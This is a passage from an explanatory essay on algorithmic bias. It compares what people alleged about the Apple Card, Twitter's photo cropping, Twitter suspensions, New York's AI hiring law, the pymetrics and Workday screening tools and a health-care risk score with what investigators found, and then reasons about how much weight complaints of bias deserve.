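The complaints did expose faults in how the card's decisions were explained and appealed. A customer service agent couldn't explain the entrepreneur's result to him, and new cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal. The law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit. The Department criticised the lack of transparency and thought that a better appeals policy could have reduced the confusion. Goldman Sachs dropped the six-month wait in November 2019, and the card's website now explains what goes into a decision. In June 2020 the companies started a programme to help rejected applicants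 qualify, and by March 2021 more than 70,000 people had joined and nearly 5,000 had been able to get a card. If Goldman Sachs had closed the matter after finding no sex bias in its model, these faults would have remained.

### Twitter's photo cropping

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that previews of pictures with a white person and a Black person often showed only the white person. In the best-known example, a very tall, narrow image had Barack Obama at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and Twitter's preview showed McConnell.

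The software used a model trained on records of where people look in pictures. The model scored each point by how likely it was to attract the eye, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a study by Twitter's own staff, explains why this exaggerates small differences. If one face scores 0.51 and the other 0.50, the software crops around the first every time, and everyone who posts the picture sees the same preview. A viral example could therefore be repeatable and still be very weak evidence of how the software crops other pictures.

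Twitter had tested the software before releasing it, using pairs of faces from different groups, such as white and Black or male and female. It recorded which face the model chose in 200 trials for each pair of groups. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), Twitter reported that its analyses so far hadn't shown racial or gender bias. But chance alone can move the result of 200 trials about 7 percentage points either way. If the model really chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would detect it only about one time in five. One user separately tested 92 pairs on a plain white background and found that the model favoured Black faces.

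Yee and colleagues then ran 10,000 trials for each pair of groups, using photographs of celebrities. The model chose the white face over the Black one 54% of the time and the woman over the man 58% of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported these results as differences of 4% and 8% from an even split. The gaps between the groups are twice as large, since 54% for white faces leaves 46% for Black ones, but they are still far smaller than most people would have guessed from the viral pictures.

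The margin of error, 1 percentage point, accounts only for chance in how the researchers paired the photographs, not for their choice of photographs or the way they combined them. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining two, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and the preference for women over men remained.

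Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane found much larger differences in an outside audit, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. For each pair of groups, they made 500 images in the long, narrow format of the Obama and McConnell picture, using standardised photographs of volunteers.

| Face chosen | Twitter's study | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| White over Black | 54% | 70% |
| White woman over Black woman | 57% | 82% |
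| White man over Black man | 52% | 59% |
| White woman over Black man | 64% | 90% |
| Woman over man | 58% | 66% |

(The first and last figures for the outside audit combine its counts for four pairs of groups.) So the users who posted the viral pictures were closer to the truth about pictures in that format than Twitter's average suggests. But the audit doesn't establish the true size of the bias either. Prabhu and colleagues found that changing the proportions, the lighting or the background could "radically transform" the results, and they warned that a company could use this to get whatever answer it wanted. Apple's cropping software, tested on the same images, strongly favoured Black faces.

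Nobody has established the cause. Yee and colleagues suggested that light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds common in celebrity photographs, and cited the user's test on a white background as support. The outside audit casts some doubt on this explanation, because it used faces from the same collection as the user's test and got the opposite result.

Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their faces. In Twitter's audit, Yee and colleagues checked 100 pictures of men and 100 of women and found no evidence that the software tended to focus on women's bodies. At most 3 crops in each group missed the head, usually because they focused on something like a number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues tested the kind of picture users had complained about, which showed women at full length on a red carpet in front of company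 logos. In 138 of 336 pictures, or 41%, the crop focused on the woman's body. Both teams attributed such crops to text and logos rather than to the bodies themselves. Twitter's audit missed how often the problem occurred because it sampled ordinary pictures rather than the unusual ones in the complaint.

By May 2021 Twitter had stopped using the cropping model on photographs of standard proportions in its phone apps and showed them in full. Yee and colleagues argued that even a model that chose each group half the time would take away people's control over how they appear, and the company concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. The decision therefore didn't depend on which measurement was right. A developer can sometimes fix a problem with less work than it would take to measure it, though few features are as easy to give up as automatic cropping.

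### Suspended Trump supporters

American conservatives have often complained that social media companies suspend them for their politics. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, summarises a study of this complaint that he and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They examined 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the presidential election in October 2020, half of whom had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second.

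The disparity is therefore real and large. The researchers also looked at what the two groups posted in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Because critics might suspect fact-checkers of leaning left, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By both sets of ratings, users who had shared the Trump hashtag posted about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The result held even when only Republicans did the rating, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works.

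The ratio of four is based on links and the 4.4 on suspended people, and Twitter also suspended accounts for other reasons, such as spam and abuse. The closeness of the two ratios therefore doesn't show that behaviour explains nearly all of the gap in suspensions. To tell whether Twitter treated the two groups differently, we would need to know how many people in each group broke its rules and what share of them it suspended. The table shows three invented platforms whose suspension rates exactly match those in the study.

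| Invented platform | Trump group: broke the rules | Of those, suspended | Biden group: broke the rules | Of those, suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 39.2% | 50% | 9% | 50% |
| Harsher on Trump supporters | 28% | 70% | 9% | 50% |
| More lenient towards Trump supporters | 49% | 40% | 9% | 50% |

Each platform suspends 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, so even the platform that is lenient towards Trump supporters suspends them 4.4 times as often as Biden supporters. The disparity can't show which of these platforms Twitter resembled, so it can't establish whether Twitter treated the two groups differently.

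David Rand, who co-wrote the study, went a little further, saying the disparity is "not evidence of bias". The disparity was some evidence of bias before anyone checked what the two groups posted, because a biased company would be likely to produce it. That evidence became much weaker once the researchers found a difference in behaviour that could also explain the disparity. Elsewhere, the press release says more carefully that the analysis doesn't rule out bias by the platforms. Rand also said his point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

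In an earlier and larger study, *Examining Factors Associated with Twitter Account Suspension*, Chowdhury, Saha and colleagues (2021) collected 240 million tweets about the election and identified 355,573 users whom Twitter had since suspended. Software classified 0.78% of the suspended users' tweets as hateful, compared with 0.43% of tweets from a similar number of users who kept their accounts. The suspended users also posted more spam, and their accounts were about half as old.

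| Share of tweets | Suspended users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 7.25% | 6.00% |
| Left-leaning | 3.97% | 5.65% |

The political difference is much smaller here than in the Nature study, perhaps because many of these users weren't very political, or because the researchers began checking for suspensions on 1 January 2021. The Nature study's nine months included the aftermath of the 6 January attack on the US Capitol, when Twitter suspended Trump. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledged they couldn't determine how closely Twitter had followed its own rules.

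Twitter (now X) and Meta, which owns Facebook, have turned away from professional fact-checkers, citing bias against Republicans. They rely instead on Community Notes, which X publishes only if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined the 19,569 notes on X that users had rated helpful between January 2023 and June 2024. About 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats, although Democrats posted more overall.

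This is good evidence that the difference in misinformation doesn't come only from fact-checkers' opinions. It isn't conclusive, because users choose which posts to write notes about. If most of the writers were Democrats, they might find more of the errors on the Republican side, and the rating system wouldn't correct this because it only filters notes that someone has written. Renault and colleagues reply that notes written out of partisanship should fail more often, but 10.4% of the notes on Republican posts succeeded, compared with 6.8% of those on Democratic posts. The study covers misleading posts, not suspensions, so it doesn't show how Twitter enforced its rules in 2020.

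In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was considering a lawsuit against YouTube over its removal of users' videos, according to MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026). Investigators were asking whether YouTube had broken its own terms of use, Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, and the inquiry could still end without a case. Whether a company followed its published rules is a better question than whether it suspended more people from one party, because investigators can answer it by comparing individual decisions with the rules. However, that comparison doesn't test whether the rules themselves are fair.

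Twitter could have tested for differential treatment by comparing how it treated users whose posts broke the same rule equally badly. A developer whose language model moderates posts can instead run a paired test, giving the model the same insult aimed once at Republicans and once at Democrats.

### What people alleged and what investigators found

| Complaint | Finding | Why they differed |
|---|---|---|
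| Gemini wouldn't depict white people | Google admitted the fault but gave no rate | They mostly agreed, because the complaints cited prompts that anyone could rerun |
| Apple Card gave women lower limits because of their sex | The regulator found no unlawful discrimination, but poor transparency | Spouses shared money but had different credit histories |
| Twitter's cropping favoured white faces | It did, by 54% to 46% in Twitter's study and by more in the viral format | The viral pictures were extreme examples, and results changed with the format |
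| Twitter suspended conservatives for their politics | It suspended Trump supporters 4.4 times as often, for reasons the data can't settle | The complaint inferred differential treatment from a disparity |

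## Unfair treatment that draws few complaints

In each of those four cases, somebody could see that something was odd. Gemini's users could see the pictures, and the couples with Apple Cards could compare their credit limits. But a person affected by an unfair decision often has nothing to compare it with.

A job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool usually gets a short email or no reply. She doesn't see the other applications, and she may not know that software scored hers. "Job-seekers are none the wiser", Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who studies hiring software, said in the Columbia News Service article *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. According to a review of the psychology by Major, Quinton and McCoy (2002), *Antecedents and Consequences of Attributions to Discrimination*, a person blames discrimination only if she concludes both that the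 treatment was unjust and that it had to do with her group. A rejected applicant can rarely check whether either is true.

She learns little more from repeated rejection, because many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a vendor whose models scored people on how they played a set of online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so all ten rejections may have come from playing the games once, though someone in that group would probably conclude that she was a weak candidate. When the researchers had 495 of the models score a random sample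 of applicants, 52 models recommended even the least successful person.

### Doubt about the cause

Attributional ambiguity is uncertainty about whether treatment reflects prejudice. *Social Stigma* (Crocker, Voelkl and colleagues, 1991) reports two experiments on it. In the first, women who got negative feedback from a man they knew to be prejudiced blamed his prejudice. In the second, 38 Black and 45 white students got feedback from a white evaluator who either could or couldn't see them. Black students were more likely than white students to attribute negative feedback to prejudice, and they suspected prejudice more when the evaluator could see them.

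The researchers had fixed the feedback in advance, so the evaluator's view of the students did not affect it. The students' suspicions depended on cues such as whether the evaluator could see them, and such cues can lead people to suspect bias that isn't there or miss bias that is. Software offers few of these cues, so an applicant who assumes that a program can't tell her race may never suspect it of bias, even if her name or college affects its output.

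Mendes, Major and colleagues (2008), in *How Attributional Ambiguity Shapes Physiological and Emotional Responses to Social Rejection*, found that both Black and white participants responded with more anger when the person rejecting them was of another race. Anger isn't the same as believing that discrimination occurred, but the result gives no reason to think that only minorities interpret a rejection differently depending on who rejects them.

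### The price of complaining

People who suspect discrimination often keep quiet about it. In 2002 Charles Stangor and colleagues gave students a failing grade and asked them to explain it. Women and Black students were more likely to blame discrimination when they answered in private, or in front of someone from their own group, than when a man or a white person was listening.

People who don't complain about discrimination may be right to be careful. In 2001 Cheryl Kaiser and Carol Miller had participants read about a Black student who had failed a test. Depending on the version, he blamed discrimination, the difficulty of the test or the quality of his own answers. Participants thought him more of a complainer when he blamed discrimination, even when the researchers had given them strong evidence that he was right.

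People also overestimate how readily they would object. In another study from 2001, Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked women how they would respond if a male job interviewer asked sexually harassing questions, such as whether they had a boyfriend. Sixty-eight per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one. The researchers then staged interviews with women who thought they were applying for a real job, and none of them refused to answer any of the questions.

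Employees have more to lose than applicants, since an employer can dismiss them or deny them promotion. Retaliation has been the most common allegation in charges filed with the EEOC for years. An allegation doesn't establish that retaliation occurred, but a worker who hears about these charges has a reason to stay silent.

Kaiser and Miller's result doesn't necessarily apply to white people who complain. In 2013 Clara Wilkins and colleagues found that the fairer white participants considered the American social order, the more favourably they judged a white person who alleged anti-white bias. So a white employee who complains may meet sympathy or contempt depending on his colleagues' views, and he often has to guess which to expect.

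### A law that relied on complaints

New York City tried to address part of this problem by law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in the city that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

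New York City's law on AI in hiring covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, for example because the employer gives its output more weight than anything else. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. Researchers at Cornell University found bias audits on the websites of only 18 of 391 employers, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). The other 373 may not use such tools, may use them in a way the law doesn't cover, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. *Null Compliance* (2024), the study itself, concludes that researchers therefore can't know whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

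The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. On its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites people to report an employer that used a tool without a bias audit, a posted summary or the required notices, but doesn't ask whether the tool treated them unfairly. A candidate whose employer gave no notice is also unlikely to know that there is anything to report.

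In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in that period, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and RiskTemplate puts the figure at 9 of 12. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department's two complaints therefore don't show how many people tried to complain.

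The department had also checked 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. One company can commit several violations, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved. The sample also included only companies that had published something, so it doesn't show how many of those that published nothing were breaking the law.

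The comptroller's staff did not find that any of these employers had discriminated. A company can post its results in the wrong place and still use a fair tool, and because the law sets no passing score, it can meet all three duties with a tool that heavily disfavours one group. The review does show that the department could not have learned about most of these problems from complaints.

The department was less concerned about the low numbers. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, its commissioner at the time, told the city council that it had "not received a significant number" of complaints and would continue an "education-first approach". She also said that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). In its reply to the comptroller, the department said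 it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had hardly looked for any. Timko and Schmidt report that it agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why people complained so rarely.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 a new mayor put Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, in charge of the department. His first priorities were hidden fees, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and the pay of delivery workers. The law firm Gibson Dunn's April summary, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), doesn't mention Local Law 144. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decisions were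 among its targets. The new division could make the department less dependent on complaints if it works on hiring tools.

Other states have put more emphasis on telling people that an employer uses AI. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January, that requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect. The state has postponed the detailed rules on what the notice must contain. Connecticut will require notice from October 2027 but won't require a bias audit. Notice removes one obstacle to complaining by telling applicants that software was involved, but they still can't see how it scored anyone else.

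### Disparities that disappear in the total

A bias audit can also miss a problem if the auditor combines too much data. American regulators use the "four-fifths rule" as a rough warning sign. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and look more closely if the result is below 0.8 and is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Earlier research by the company's own staff had also combined the data and found no cause for concern.

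Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, using only the roughly 40% of applicants who had stated their race.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions that failed the four-fifths rule | Share that failed after correction for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 136 | 10.6% |
| Asian applicants | 883 | 75 | 5.3% |
| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 46 | 0.8% |
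| White applicants | 877 | 17 | 0.5% |

Pooling hides these results because a group's losses at one position cancel its gains at another. The city's guidance on Local Law 144 gives an example of an auditor calculating the ratios from many employers' combined data. If Black applicants to the positions that failed had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have gone forward. The figure for Asian applicants is higher, about 29,300, because many more of them applied.

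These are disparities, and the study didn't examine whether the games predicted job performance. The models didn't use race, and pymetrics had tried to remove such gaps from each one. But the applicants had no way to find out that a gap existed, including the white applicants for the four positions that, by the percentages in the table, still failed after the correction.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

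Sometimes the people affected don't even learn that anyone made a decision. Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex needs, and use software to choose whom to invite. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software gave each patient a risk score, and those in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

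The software didn't use race. Its score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and Black and white patients with the same score did cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had worse access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing the gap in illness at the threshold would have raised the Black share of automatic candidates from 18% to 47%.

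Patients couldn't have detected this, because they didn't see their scores and hospitals don't notify people they aren't inviting. Someone whose diabetes got worse might have blamed her doctor or her diet, but not a ranking she had never heard of.

A paired test would also have missed the problem, because the software did not use race. So would an audit of how accurately it predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had a separate measure of how ill the patients were and compared the score with it.

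The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the software to predict health as well as cost, that excess fell by 84%. The study compared only Black and white patients, but the mechanism isn't specific to race. Software that uses cost to measure need will underestimate the needs of anyone who gets too little care, which could include white patients who live hours from a hospital.

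### One applicant who persisted

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, and that none hired him. According to his lawsuit, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. Most applicants never learn even that much, but Mobley still knew nothing about how the software treated other people, and his rejections could also have come from bad luck or from applying for the wrong jobs.

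Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him, as Seyfarth notes. The court then rejected his argument that Workday was an "employment agency" but accepted that it could be liable as an "agent", because employers had plausibly handed it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In 2025 the court let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* cites a figure of 1.1 billion rejections through Workday's platform, though one person can account for many of them.

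On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled on Workday's latest attempt to have claims thrown out. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she allowed claims under California law to go ahead, even for applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employers are. One of the three plaintiffs who had joined Mobley can argue that the software infers illness from signs such as medical leave. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims, Law360 reported.

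No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Mobley has so far won access to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and data from the other. Workday's records could show how its tools treated applicants of different groups, which no applicant could work out from rejections alone. Reaching that stage took him more than three years and required lawyers and a judge willing to let him try again, so his case doesn't suggest that other people with a valid grievance will do the same.

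The June ruling also shows how much an inquiry that begins with a complaint depends on who complained. FaithLinh Rowe, another plaintiff, tried to add a claim that the software disadvantaged her as an Asian American. The judge dismissed it without considering whether it was true, because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it. Until then, the race claims in the case had concerned only Black applicants. If the tools disadvantage Asian or white applicants, the lawsuit may never reveal it.

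### How much silence can show

How much a lack of complaints counts as evidence depends on how likely a harmed person is to complain. Suppose a screening model wrongly rejects 1,000 people from one group. If each has a one in ten chance of complaining, it is almost impossible that none of them will, so receiving no complaints would be excellent evidence that the model had not wrongly rejected them. If the chance is one in 1,000, the employer will receive no complaints 37% of the time. UMass Amherst estimates that fewer than 1% of people who experience discrimination at work file a charge, and rejected applicants usually know less than employees do.

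Chatbot users have the advantage of seeing the answers they get. An outright refusal, like Gemini's refusal to draw a white couple, is easy to notice and post online. But a user who gets slightly worse career advice because of her name sees only an ordinary answer. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore mostly hear about blatant faults and may miss a smaller difference that affects far more people.

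So a developer that gets few complaints from Black users can't conclude that its model treats them well, and the same is true of white users. A screening model may favour white names or Black ones, but rejected applicants would get the same email either way. A white man turned down by a model that favours Black names may suspect bias because of something he has read, or he may assume that someone better applied. He has no better way to check than Mobley had. White workers file very few race discrimination charges, but that doesn't show that employers rarely mistreat them, just as two complaints in two years didn't show that New York's employers were obeying the law.

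## Should a perception gap lower the weight of a complaint?

If a lack of complaints is weak evidence about a model, a developer has to decide how much weight to give a complaint. The argument for giving less weight to some groups' complaints has four steps.

1. Members of some groups overestimate how much discrimination their group faces.
2. People who overestimate discrimination complain more often when nothing is wrong.
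3. A complaint from a member of such a group is therefore weaker evidence of a fault.
4. A developer that can't investigate everything should give weaker evidence less of its time.

A person can accept this argument without disliking the group. People react more slowly to a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast, even though they know it will also go off in a fire. The argument also isn't specific to any group, so anyone who uses it against white users has to use it against Black or Asian users wherever the same facts hold.

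### What the argument gets right

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds of a fault before the complaint by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a complaint if there is a fault) / (chance of a complaint if there isn't).

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a certain fault. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. One user would complain 90% of the time if the fault existed and 60% of the time if it didn't. Her complaint raises the odds to 0.25 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.375, or a 27% chance. A second user would also complain 90% of the time if the fault existed, but only 10% of the time if it didn't. His complaint alone would raise the odds to 0.25 × 0.9/0.1 = 2.25, or a 69% chance.

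So the third step is sound if the second is true, and the difference can be large. But the second step has to be about the ratio, not how often people complain. Someone who would complain 15% of the time with a fault and 10% of the time without one complains much less than the first user, yet her complaint also raises the chance of a fault to only 27%. If believing that discrimination is widespread makes people more likely to report real and imaginary faults by the same factor, their complaints are as informative as anyone else's.

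### Whether the premises hold

Whether the first premise is true depends on the belief. People who think that white applicants do worse than Black applicants in entry-level hiring overestimate discrimination against white applicants, but people who thought that Harvard held most white applicants to a higher standard did not. Earle and Hodson's scores are limited evidence, but they suggest that Black respondents and white Democrats overestimate too. A developer that discounted complaints from every group whose members might overestimate would discount nearly everyone's, leaving the relative priority of those complaints unchanged.

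Nobody seems to have tested the second premise directly. The best evidence for it is the study by Asch and colleagues, in which Republican-voting states reported more side effects from COVID-19 vaccines but not from flu vaccines. There is also some laboratory evidence from Crocker and colleagues. Black students in their experiment blamed prejudice for bad feedback more often when the evaluator could see them, although the researchers had fixed the feedback in advance. If that result supports discounting anyone's complaints, it supports discounting those of Black students, which people who make the argument seldom intend. The result also concerns what the students thought, and other experiments found that Black students and women often don't voice such suspicions.

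Several findings count against the premise. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Brief of Amici Curiae NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 41% of Black, 25% of Asian, 20% of Hispanic and 8% of white American workers said they had experienced racial discrimination in hiring, pay or promotion. In Pew's 2025 survey, 45% of white adults said white people face at least some discrimination. The two surveys covered different people, and the belief isn't only about work. But if believing in discrimination easily led people to see it in their own careers, well over 8% of white workers should have reported it. Raval's figures on fraud victims, discussed earlier, also count against the premise.

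Even if both premises were true, they would not be enough to support the third step, because a developer usually knows at most the complainant's group, not her beliefs. Suppose people who overestimate discrimination behave like the first user in the example, who complains 60% of the time when there is no fault, and everyone else behaves like the second, who does so 10% of the time. In a group where half the members overestimate, the average is 35%, and a complaint raises the chance of a fault to 39%. In a group where a quarter do, the average is 22.5%, and the chance rises to 50%. That difference is much smaller than if the developer knew the complainant's beliefs, when the chance would be 27% for someone who overestimates and 69% for anyone else. The real difference between groups could be even smaller, because Americans' beliefs about discrimination against white people depend more on party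 than on race.

A complaint's content usually matters more than the politics of the person making it or how accurately they perceive discrimination. Prompts that anyone can rerun, like the ones about Gemini's couples, are good evidence whatever the user's politics. Musk's post about Claude would have been just as uninformative from someone with an accurate view of American hiring.

### Sorting when time is short

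The fourth step assumes that a developer should investigate the most credible complaints first, but the developer should also consider how much harm each alleged fault would do. One complaint might have a 27% chance of being right and concern 10,000 people, while another has a 69% chance and concerns 1,000. The expected number of people affected is then 2,700 for the first and 690 for the second. If the harm to each person is similar and the tests cost the same, the developer should investigate the less credible complaint first.

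Testing fewer complaints from a less trusted group also skews the developer's own records. Suppose two groups each file 300 complaints, and a quarter of each group's complaints are justified. A developer that trusts the first group more tests 200 of its complaints and confirms 50, but tests only 20 of the second group's and confirms 5. The list of confirmed faults then has ten times as many from the first group, so readers may conclude that the developer was right to trust it more. Comparing confirmation rates would correct this impression, since both are 25%, but a developer that tested none of the second group's complaints would have no rate to compare.

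If Covert's sources are right, the EEOC is doing something similar by closing other cases quickly to make time for claims from white men, though the argument suggests the opposite priority. The Pennsylvania care worker whose case it closed after five days said that a colleague had called her "colored" and had only been told to apologise. She also said her employer fired her on 13 July for missing a meeting scheduled for 18 July. An investigator could have checked those dates in an afternoon. The discrepancy might have been a misunderstanding, but an agency that sorts cases by type before reading them closely will miss details like this, whichever groups it prefers.

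### Rerunning the case

A developer can investigate a complaint of bias by running the case again with only the group changed. An employment investigator can't do this, because a worker can't repeat the same week as a member of another race. Suppose the rerun shows a fault 80% of the time when there is one and 4% of the time when there isn't. A positive result is then 20 times as likely when the fault is real as when it isn't. The table continues the example.

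| Chance of a fault | User who often complains without cause | User who seldom does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the complaint | 20% | 20% |
| After the complaint | 27% | 69% |
| If the rerun then shows a fault | 88% | 98% |
| If the rerun shows none | 7% | 32% |

If the rerun is positive, the developer should fix the model in either case, so the developer's opinion of the user hardly matters. The two cases differ more after a negative result. A 32% chance of a serious fault is too high to ignore, so the developer should test again in a different way, for instance with the instructions that a business had given the model. If the second test is as good as the first and its errors are unrelated, another negative result lowers the two figures to 2% and 9%. Repeating the first test wouldn't achieve this, because it would probably miss the same things again.

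A rerun needs more than one pair of prompts to be this informative. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, but it accepted the white-named candidate and rejected the other in only 4.0% of pairs. GPT-5.4-mini, which showed no clear preference, did so in 3.6%. A single pair in which the white candidate wins therefore barely helps to tell the two models apart. The models differ more clearly across all the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. White names won 68% of those pairs with GPT-3.5-turbo and 49% with GPT-5.4-mini. An auditor would need about 44 such pairs on average, or roughly 750 pairs in all, to make a lean like GPT-3.5-turbo's 20 times more likely than an even split. A language model can process that many in a few hours or less.

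A developer can't always rerun the case behind a complaint. The user may not have kept the prompt, or the employer may refuse to share its instructions. The developer then has to judge how believable the complaint is, and the person's own record is a much better guide than a survey of people who share her race. If nine of her last ten complaints proved correct, it would be unreasonable to give the eleventh less weight because of how other people answered a survey.

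### A court rule based on the same reasoning

American courts applied a version of this argument for more than four decades. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the Supreme Court considered a rule that required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence of discrimination. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, interviewed for a management post in 2019, and the agency gave it to a lesbian colleague. Days after the interview, her supervisors removed her from her job. She accepted a demotion to the secretarial work she had started in and took a large pay cut, and the agency gave her old position to a gay man.

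Workers rarely have direct proof of an employer's motive, so courts often use a three-stage procedure. The worker first shows that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The employer then gives a legitimate reason, and the worker tries to show that it is a pretext. The first stage is meant to be easy. But in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, a majority-group worker also had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that hers was "that unusual employer who discriminates against the majority". She could use statistics about the employer or show that a member of the minority group had made the decision. Ames had neither kind of evidence, and she lost. Four other appeals courts had adopted or suggested similar rules.

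The rule had a statistical rationale. In 1978 the Supreme Court had explained that the first stage works because an unexplained rejection of a qualified worker is more likely than not to be discriminatory. In a 1993 decision quoted in the Legal Defense Fund's brief, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., reasoned that this inference doesn't hold for white workers, because discrimination against them is "relatively uncommon in our society".

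As a hypothetical example, suppose an unexplained rejection is four times as likely from an employer that discriminates against the worker's group as from one that doesn't. If 30% of employers discriminate against the group, a rejection raises the chance that this employer does to 63%, which is more likely than not. If 5% do, a rejection raises the chance to only 17%. To reach 68%, the worker then needs further evidence that is about ten times as likely if the employer discriminates as if it doesn't. The background circumstances were supposed to provide that evidence.

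This discount differs from the one in the four-step argument because the courts started from a lower chance of discrimination, whoever described it, and didn't assume that white or heterosexual workers are unreliable witnesses. A developer could reason in the same way and start at 2% instead of 20% for complaints of bias against white people. A complaint from the more reliable user would then raise the chance to 16%, and a positive rerun would raise it to 79%. But the developer would have to base the 2% on the model, not on American employers, because most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested leaned towards Black names.

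### Why the Court rejected the rule

In June 2025 the Court unanimously rejected the rule. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's opinion (FindLaw, 2025) relies mainly on the wording of the law, which forbids discrimination against "any individual" and doesn't distinguish between majorities and minorities. She also wrote that earlier decisions had applied the same standard to everyone, and that the Court had repeatedly warned against rigid versions of the first stage. Ohio's lawyer agreed at the hearing that Ames should have the same burden as other workers, but the state argued that the rule didn't impose a heavier one. The Court pointed out that the appeals court had said that it did, and had called the rest of Ames's first-stage case "easy to make".

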